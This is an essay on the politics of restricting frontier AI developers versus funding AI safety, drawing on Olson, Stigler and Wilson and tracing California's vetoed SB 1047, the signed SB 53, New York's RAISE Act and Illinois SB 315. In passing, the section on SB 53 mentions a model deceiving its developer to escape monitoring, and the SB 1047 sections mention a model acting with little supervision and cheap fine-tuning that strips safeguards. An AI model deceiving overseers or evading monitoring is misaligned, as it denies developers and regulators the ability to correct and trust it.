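# The Politics of Restricting AI Development and of Funding AI Safety

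## Why might safety budgets be easier to pass than limits on AI developers?

The risks of advanced artificial intelligence range from fraud and cyberattacks to systems that their own developers cannot reliably control. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives two reasons for concern: people can copy software without limit, so one harmful use can spread very fast, and researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work. Governments can restrict the companies that build the most capable systems. They can also join donors and the companies themselves in funding work that makes those systems safer. Funding looks politically easier, since few people object to research and many companies object to regulation. Economists and political scientists developed theories between the 1960s and the 1980s that may explain why, though these theories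 also give some reasons to doubt it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first paired the two approaches in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He thought governments probably could not prevent the development of any technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order.

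### Two ladders

A restriction is any binding limit or duty on developing or releasing AI. Restrictions can be ranked roughly by strictness. Disclosure duties are the mildest and require a developer to publish its safety plans or report serious incidents. Required tests and audits come next, and they oblige the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities or let an outsider check it. Liability makes the developer pay for harm its model causes but lets it choose its own precautions. Licensing requires the developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. A pause stops some activity for a time, and a ban stops it with no end date. The term "hard limits" covers pauses, bans, export controls on chips and moratoriums on building data centres.

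The order is approximate, because open-ended liability could cost a company more than a lenient licence. Some proposals also don't fit in this order. Ball would let private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to join. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The scheme is voluntary, so it is not a restriction, though its appeal depends on companies fearing one.

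Safety spending is public, philanthropic or company money for research, testing and institutions meant to make AI safer. The easiest form to set up is a safety team inside an AI company, which management can create or dissolve on its own. Philanthropy needs a willing donor, and research grants from a public agency need a legislature to vote the money. The hardest to set up are government safety institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which need staff and a mandate as well as a budget. Only public grants and institutes need political approval, so they are the most comparable to restrictions.

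Safety funding and restrictions on developers sometimes overlap. A law that requires a developer to spend money on safety is a restriction, because the developer cannot refuse. Creating a safety institute with the power to compel tests is both a funding measure and a restriction, and companies may support the institute's budget while opposing its powers.

### Three meanings of "politically easier"

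One measure can be easier than another in the sense that more people support it in polls, that a legislature is more likely to adopt it, or that it is more likely to last once adopted. A measure that is easier in one sense is often not easier in another. Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, gives a well-known American example in his textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks on buyers at gun shows, but Congress repeatedly voted the proposal down. The National Rifle Association had members in many states, money from manufacturers and a record of punishing politicians who wavered, while the future victims of gun violence, as Cameron observes, do not yet know who they are.

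A policy can also be repealed after it passes. In 1988 Congress added catastrophic coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Policy specialists had designed the change, and better-off retirees were to pay for it through higher premiums. After the law passed, their protests grew into what Cameron calls a firestorm, and Congress repealed it.

"Political acceptability" means how likely a measure is to pass and stay in place, given voters, interest groups and officials. Popularity affects this likelihood, but the gun case suggests that the effect can be weak.

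### Why small groups organise better than large ones

The economist Mancur Olson made the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The Institute of Economic Affairs, in *Tackling the problem of pressure group politics*, calls the book the definitive treatment of concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, but notes that Friedrich Hayek had described the pattern in 1944.

Suppose a policy is worth *G* in total to a group of *N* members, who share the gain equally. One member can contribute to a campaign for the policy at a cost of *c*, which raises the chance of success by *p*. Her expected gain from contributing is *pG/N*, so if she is self-interested, she contributes only if *pG/N* is greater than *c*. That condition is often easy to meet when *N* is five, but it almost never holds when *N* is 300 million, however large *G* may be. Members are also tempted to let others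 pay for the campaign because they would still benefit from the policy, which economists call the free-rider problem.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied the idea to regulation. He concluded from Olson's work that compact groups of producers would out-organise consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he treated legislation as something an industry buys from a political party with votes and resources. Voters learn little about most bills, because learning takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. If a policy costs each of them only a small amount, finding out about it is not worth their time. He therefore claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

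Stigler expected people who lose from a law to "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation" if they can act together, and this is the part of his paper most relevant to AI restrictions. He studied laws that require a licence to practise an occupation. Barbers' customers are numerous and scattered, and each loses little from such a law. But a small occupation that works for only a few employers in one industry would struggle to get a licensing law, because the employers would fight it.

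Stigler's evidence was thinner than his reputation suggests. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler said his results on occupational licensing were not robust, and more than half of his regression coefficients were statistically insignificant.

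Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later developed a more general version of Stigler's theory, in which officials balance support from producers against support from consumers, so the organised side seldom gets everything. He still defends Stigler's broader insights. But according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he also accepts in his later views that some rules bring real gains in health or safety even as they hamper competition.

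### Wilson's four cases

Stigler's rule does not explain why legislatures sometimes pass laws that industries hate. The political scientist James Q. Wilson addressed this question in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of nine American regulatory programmes. According to DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), Wilson found the view that industries control their regulators much too simple. He asked instead who bears the costs of a policy and who receives the benefits. The table gives his four cases, with examples from Cameron.

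| | A few people or firms gain | Many people gain a little each |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people or firms pay** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise. Example: unions against employers on workplace safety. | Entrepreneurial politics: only the opponents organise. Example: closing tax loopholes. |
| **Many people pay a little each** | Client politics: only the supporters organise. Example: price supports for sugar growers. | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises. Example: defence against asteroids. |

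"Entrepreneurial" refers to the politician or campaigner who has to rally a scattered public against an organised opponent. In Wilson's scheme, that person can win. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994.

Most AI restrictions fit the entrepreneurial case. The public would share the benefit of fewer accidents and less misuse, while a handful of companies would bear the cost. Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market favours a few large producers because training a leading model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap.

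Safety spending is harder to classify. Taxpayers each pay very little and a limited set of researchers receives the money, so it looks like client politics. But the researchers are a much weaker client than sugar growers, and everyone would benefit from the safety their work is supposed to produce. In that respect, the closest case in the table is asteroid defence. Cameron notes that no group really opposes it and none is well organised to support it.

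Cameron also objects to Wilson's categories because politics partly determines who bears a policy's costs and who benefits, since drafters can rewrite a bill to shift the costs. He therefore sorts policies by which side has organised. An AI restriction, for example, loses some opponents if it exempts small developers and gains some supporters if it creates paid work for auditors.

### A worked example

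A hypothetical example shows how far the incentives differ. If a rule cost five AI companies $200 million each and brought the public $10 billion in benefits, the benefits would be ten times the total cost, but they would come to only about $30 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

Suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. A company that paid for the whole campaign would save $50 million on average (a quarter of $200 million), so it would go ahead even if the other four companies contributed nothing. Six cents from each American would match the $20 million, but nobody has a way to collect it. A citizen with $30 at stake would spend more than $30 worth of her time just reading the bill.

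By contrast, a $100 million safety budget has almost no opponents. It costs each American about 30 cents, too little for any taxpayer to study that line of the federal budget, and no AI company loses money by it. But its supporters also have little to spend on lobbying. If forty research groups share the funds, each receives $2.5 million on average, one-eightieth of what each company has at stake in the rule. A group whose lobbying raised the budget's chances by one percentage point would gain $25,000 in expectation, which would not pay a lobbyist's salary.

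Safety budgets avoid strong opposition only while they are small. A $10 billion budget would cost about $30 per person and would compete for money with programmes whose beneficiaries are politically organised.

The example also makes the rule look easier to pass than it would be, because it assumes everyone knows the benefit is $10 billion. DeLong reports a criticism of Wilson by the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who pointed out that often nobody knows how costs and benefits will fall. With AI, a company can estimate what an audit would cost it, but experts disagree about how much harm, if any, the audit would prevent. Being able to put a number on their losses probably widens opponents' advantage.

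### Veto points

The structure of American government adds to the advantage. Bills face several veto points, which are stages at which one actor can stop a measure. An ordinary federal bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, usually a filibuster in the Senate (which 41 of the 100 senators can sustain), and then the president. States have veto points too. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Because opponents need to win at only one stage, a bill with an 80% chance at each of five independent stages would have about a 33% chance of passing them all.

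Safety funding can avoid some of the obstacles that limits on developers face. Congress must pass some kind of funding bill every year, and a small item can go into a large bill that members are reluctant to vote down. Cameron lists using omnibus and appropriations bills among the standard tactics of client politics, where supporters want to pass a measure before anyone else pays attention.

A safety budget could be easier to adopt than a restriction but harder to keep, especially if its beneficiaries are too weak to defend it. A law normally stays in force unless it is repealed, and a repeal has to pass through the same veto points the law did. Most American agencies, by contrast, need Congress to renew their funding each year.

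### What the theory predicts

If this account is right, companies that would have to pay for restrictions on AI developers should organise against them, and lawmakers should weaken, delay or abandon the restrictions. More costly restrictions should face more opposition, so disclosure requirements should pass more often than liability or licensing rules, and hard limits should seldom pass. A costly rule that became law intact, despite developers' objections and without much public attention, would count against the theory.

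Safety budgets will probably pass quietly and stay small. Their beneficiaries are weak, and Stigler argues that any group that wins public money has to share it with other claimants. He gave the example of research funding, where leading universities had found no way to exclude others. Each existing safety group therefore has less reason to lobby for a larger total. But in the same paper, Stigler credited the education industry with "masterful skill" in obtaining public funds and put federal payments to universities and colleges at more than $3 billion a year, so research is evidently not always a weak cause. AI safety groups might do much better if universities across the country came to see the money as theirs. A safety budget that reached the billions without a crisis would suggest that universities had begun to do so.

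Salience, meaning how much an issue affects people's votes rather than their answers to pollsters, could overturn both predictions. Cameron allows that politicians sometimes serve an unorganised public when they expect it to become angry enough to vote on the issue. A disaster can make the public that angry for a while. Opponents then do best to delay until attention fades, by arguing that nobody should legislate in a crisis and that the matter needs more study. With AI, more study is itself a kind of safety spending, so a legislator who opposes restrictions may have a reason to support research budgets. Attention could also harm a safety budget, because once the parties divide over AI, a budget line that nobody used to notice becomes a target.

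Sustained organising can partly substitute for a crisis. Cameron gives the example of drugs for rare diseases, which companies had neglected because so few people would buy them. Representative Henry Waxman and others helped the patients organise, and Congress then voted to subsidise the drugs.

### The rival prediction: incumbents want the rules

But Stigler's theory also suggests that the largest AI developers should want some restrictions, particularly licensing. He held that every industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of competitors, and that firms usually prefer this to cash subsidies, which new entrants would share. When he wrote, the federal airline regulator had not approved a new trunk airline since Congress created the agency in 1938.

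Safety rules can favor large companies over small ones even when nobody intends it. Conversable Economist reports Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Similarly, a fixed compliance cost of $200 million would take 1% of the revenue of an AI company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $200 million.

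Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes this argument against new AI laws in general. Citing Olson and Stigler, he expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. In effect, he moves AI regulation from Wilson's entrepreneurial case to client politics, where incumbents benefit and weaker competition harms the public. The argument supports his wider case for relying on existing law, such as fraud and negligence law, instead of passing new laws, but it does not depend on that case. Vipra and Korinek, who favour regulating the most capable models, also warn that leading developers might lobby to keep rivals out.

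The two forecasts differ on which firms will support restrictions and which will oppose them. If the politics depends on what restrictions cost firms, the biggest developers should oppose them, and smaller firms should object less as long as the law exempts them. If it depends on using regulation to keep competitors out of the market, the biggest developers should support licensing and oppose exemptions, while start-ups and the makers of freely downloadable models lead the opposition to licensing.

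Many proposals apply only to models above a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and Ball points out that the frontier moves so fast that a fixed threshold soon covers smaller firms. A market leader might therefore oppose a rule when only leaders have to comply, then defend the same rule a few years later when it burdens newcomers.

A company's public support for regulation is poor evidence of its motive. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI had called for more regulation of AI by 2023. A company would do that if it wanted to shut out rivals, but also if it expected a law anyway and hoped for a mild one. The changes a company requests to a particular bill, especially to its thresholds, exemptions and penalties, are better evidence because they are much less likely to fit both motives.

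## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to keep very large AI models from causing mass deaths or comparable disasters. It won all nine recorded committee and floor votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, giving a reason that many supporters considered a pretext. Industry had fought the bill and lost in both chambers, so the theory of organised interests is incomplete without an explanation of why the bill failed only at the last veto point.

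### What the bill required

The duties fell mainly on developers of "covered models", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. A developer who fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the main threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

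The bill covered only "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did what would be a crime if a person did it; and other similarly grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

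Before training a model, a developer covered by the bill had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer then had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

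Developers had further duties once a model was in use. From 2026 they had to hire an independent auditor each year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. A developer had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request. It could not silence or punish employees who warned the attorney general or the labour commissioner of an unreasonable risk, even if it had broken no law. Firms that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

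The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million or $30 million, which a leading developer could easily pay. But the attorney general could also seek uncapped damages, including punitive damages, so a company whose model helped cause a disaster might have owed far more than the penalty.

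The bill's one spending measure would have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if a later state budget paid for it.

### Was it a restriction?

Supporters described the bill differently depending on whom they were answering. The Assembly committee's staff, replying to critics, wrote that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban models above any level of computing power. After the veto, Wiener complained that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

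SB 1047 was a restriction in the broad sense, because it would have put binding duties on developers, but it did not set a hard limit. A company could have trained a model of any size if it took the required precautions. The closest thing to a limit was the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the developer would have made the first judgement of that risk.

An earlier draft was closer to licensing. The version the committee considered in June 2024 would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before each release. The final bill still required audits but no longer made release depend on them.

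### From introduction to the governor's desk

The votes below come from the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Early reports gave slightly different totals for the last two.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
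| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and late August, and two rounds mattered most. The June amendments mostly tightened it. Until then, a developer could avoid nearly all the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous abilities and would not come close to having them. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, objected that the developer had to decide this before training the model, when it had nothing to test, and called this a "perpetual catch-22". The privacy committee accepted the point and abolished the exemption,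 so every developer of a covered model had to do the assessments. The committee also made outside audits compulsory and replaced a vague duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition. However, it loosened the shutdown duty by limiting it to copies that the developer controlled.

The August amendments mostly loosened the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would have overseen developers, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. He also removed the penalty of perjury for false certificates, the requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices, and the courts' explicit power to order a model shut down or deleted.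 Civil penalties would apply only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat.

He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Instead of providing some assurance that its model was safe, a developer now had to be as careful as a reasonable person in its position. This is the usual test in negligence cases, and it would give a careful but unlucky company a defence. Some of the August changes added duties, however. Developers now had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the regulator.

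The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the August changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. Yet opposition in the Senate grew from one vote against the stricter bill in May to nine against the milder version in August. The text alone can't explain this increase, and the most likely cause is the campaign against the bill.

### Who fought it and who backed it

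Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic, which develops frontier models, took that position only after the August amendments. The Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations, told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill.

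Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an editorial against the veto, gives the fullest account of the lobbying. It reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill and hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied hard as well. Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which was unusual for a state measure. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "ill informed". Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna criticised it too, and Transformer reports that Google was a major donor to all three.

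Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed the bill. Unions, including the Screen Actors Guild, also endorsed it, as did a group of Hollywood figures who sent Newsom an open letter. Some employees of leading AI companies told him that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate". Polls found majority support for it.

This line-up fits neither forecast from the theory of regulation very well. Google and OpenAI opposed a bill that would have raised the cost of building a frontier model, which counts against the view that incumbents want such rules. But compliance costs do not fully explain the opposition either, because a venture capital firm led it even though the bill exempted any model costing less than $100 million. One possible reason is that investors in start-ups feared the bill would end the free release of large models, which many start-ups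 build on.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters argued that the bill required little of companies beyond what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta had each voluntarily committed to the White House and other governments to test their models for dangerous abilities. Such promises are weakest when a company is racing a competitor and testing would delay a release. A legal duty would have bound the competitor too. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, Wiener answered that its letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

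Supporters also argued that a state that waits for proof of harm will probably act too late, because legislatures are slow and dangerous abilities may spread quickly once a model has them.

Opponents could answer that the companies' existing commitments were a reason to leave the matter to the federal government. The Chamber wanted a national approach, because differing state laws would be costly to follow, and national security is normally a federal concern. This argument is good in principle, but it depended on Congress passing a law, and Congress showed little sign of doing so in 2024.

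The most serious objection concerned open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and modify them. A developer can't recall a published model or control what others do with it. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the person who intends harm, and that companies would stop publishing models if they were liable for every misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI start-up founder, warned that the bill would "devastate the open-source community".

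Wiener and his allies had answers to much of this criticism. After June, the shutdown requirement no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model took over responsibility for it, while those who spent less had no duties. The original developer was liable only if its model had materially contributed to the harm.

The original developer was still responsible for versions that others had modified with up to nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training. Much less retraining than that can change how a model behaves. The committee's analysis cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), and a leaked estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. If others can remove a model's safeguards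 that easily, taking reasonable care might mean not publishing a very capable model at all.

Supporters could accept that conclusion, since in their view nobody should publish a model that anyone can cheaply turn into a weapon. Opponents saw it as confirmation that the bill threatened open release. The two sides disagreed partly about how dangerous future models would be, which nobody could measure in 2024.

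Some other objections were wrong about the bill's text. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claimed that developers could go to jail for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software", but the perjury clause, before Wiener removed it, punished only false statements to the state. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna said the bill forced companies to follow guidance that did not exist, but the final text only required developers to "consider" guidance from federal and other bodies.

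### Newsom's stated reason

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated AI models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covered only large models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also argued that the bill would burden harmless uses, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based partly on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

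The first half had some merit, and the committee had partly conceded it in its analysis. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The committee acknowledged that smaller models might one day cause critical harm and that models above the threshold might turn out harmless, which is why it let an agency adjust the threshold. But the agency could not change the $100 million floor, so a dangerous model that cost less would have remained outside the law until the legislature amended it.

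Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and supported the bill, found it absurd to veto a law for covering too little. Newsom had earlier expressed concern about a "chilling effect". Mowshowitz took this to mean the effect on smaller developers, whom the cost floor existed to protect. If Newsom thought the bill was too narrow, he could have signed it and asked for another.

The second half is more coherent, but it applies poorly to SB 1047. The bill's duties applied to each model rather than each application, so a company that had assessed a model before release would not have had to assess it again for every customer-service chatbot. Rules based on use can govern a hospital's medical software, but they might do little to prevent the harms the bill targeted, since someone building a biological weapon will not obey a law against using AI for it. Mowshowitz argued that only the developer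 can prevent such misuse, and that rules for every use would burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have.

### The rival explanations

Mowshowitz offered three other motives: worry about the effect on the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's hopes of becoming president. The first could mean either honest doubt about the bill or concern for the state's income.

The argument that lobbying caused the veto is that opponents had access to Newsom and got the result they wanted. They hired someone close to him, and a donor close to him reportedly pressed for a veto. Newsom also asked Li to help lead the group that would design a replacement. Fortune (2024) noted that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Opponents thus had a good chance to influence him, but this does not show that he would have signed the bill without their lobbying,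 and supporters lobbied too. Lobbyists also supply arguments, so it is hard to tell from outside whether they persuaded Newsom or he yielded to them.

There is less direct evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill to protect state revenue than there is for the other explanations. California depends heavily on income tax from high earners, many of whom own technology shares, and Newsom points out early in his veto message that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he never mentions tax in the message, and a governor could also value the industry for its jobs and prestige.

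Newsom's presidential ambitions are a plausible explanation for the veto. Transformer concluded that he could not risk alienating wealthy donors before a possible presidential campaign. Most voters supported the bill in polls, so a politician who simply followed the polls would have signed it. Putting donors ahead of voters made sense only if few voters would remember the veto, which was a reasonable bet in 2024. But the theory is hard to test, because ambition could have explained signing the bill equally well, as a bid for popularity.

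There is more evidence that Newsom had honest doubts about the bill than its angriest supporters admitted. Serious people thought that the bill's threshold was crude and that the danger to open models was real. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Even Mowshowitz found one informed observer, Dean Ball, who wrote the private-certification proposal, who thought at least some of the message was sincere.

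### What the evidence can separate

Newsom's other decisions show that he was not generally hostile to regulating AI. The law firm Pillsbury counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him that year. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that he had signed "over a dozen" in the previous 30 days, and California Compute puts the number at 17. The early ones addressed issues such as sexual deepfakes, digital clones of celebrities and election tampering.

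However, the 17 signatures do not show whether the governor vetoed SB 1047 because of honest doubt or lobbying. He would have signed such bills if he sincerely preferred to regulate particular uses, but also if he wanted to look active without angering the largest developers, whose main business these laws barely touched. The bills also had a political advantage that SB 1047 lacked, since actors and candidates know that deepfakes may target them and can organise.

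Newsom also disagreed that states should leave the subject to Congress, which was the Chamber's main argument and one that members of Congress had pressed. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

The claim that size was the decisive problem has held up worst. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group. Its task, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was to develop a framework for regulating frontier models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that again singled out large developers. He may have changed his mind about size after hearing the group's evidence, but more probably his main objection had been to what SB 1047 would have made large developers do or pay.

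The remaining explanations are lobbying, ambition and sincere worry about the industry, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most. Each would have led Newsom to veto the stronger bill and sign the weaker one, and more than one could easily have influenced him. Private correspondence or testimony from his staff might settle the question, particularly if it showed whether his office had asked Wiener for specific changes and what happened to those requests.

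The legislature did not override the veto. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill won in August.

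## Which rules for frontier AI developers have passed since, and what was given up?

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier-safety law in the United States. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three make developers publish what they do about catastrophic risk, but none makes them pay damages if a catastrophe happens.

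### California's second attempt

Newsom's working group published its final report in June 2025, which strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, who rewrote SB 53 around it the next month. His July version also called for independent audits from 2030, but amendments in September removed them. A California Legislature analysis lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September.

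The Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047 had passed 30–9, so the weaker bill did not do noticeably better with senators, but the governor signed it after vetoing SB 1047.

*SB 53* (full text at GovBuddy) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as before. It sets no minimum training cost. Instead, it places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

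A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects its model weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

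SB 53 does not require any particular test, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers choose their own thresholds and precautions, so a company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

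SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. But it is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can fine a company for failing to publish a document or for making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, without having to show any harm or imminent threat.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, where SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. Some of the weakening is in the definition of such an incident. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model weights as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside a test and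 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects others. A state department will recommend updates to the thresholds each year but cannot change them itself, as the agency in SB 1047 could have. SB 53 also revives the plan for CalCompute, which again depends on funding in a later budget.

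### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with language close to SB 53's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

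New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it also requires large developers to register with the state, name responsible contacts and pay fees towards the cost of oversight. In both states, the legislature had voted for a stronger bill, and the strongest provisions were dropped when it reached the governor.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The auditor mainly checks whether a company does what it has promised, not whether its models are safe.

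The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to anintent, a small website that cites NBC News. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, summarises the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can enforce them.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
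|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Over 10^26 operations and $100m in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| **Testing** | Assess each model before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow own framework; summarise assessments | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| **Outside audit** | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
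| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Liability for harm** | Uncapped damages in suits by the attorney general | None added | None added | None added |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| **Outcome** | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed July 2026 |

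The theory that costly rules attract organised opposition does not easily explain the unanimous House vote in Illinois. One explanation is that the audit costs companies little, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor and writes the framework that the auditor will check. Auditors also stand to gain work from the requirement.

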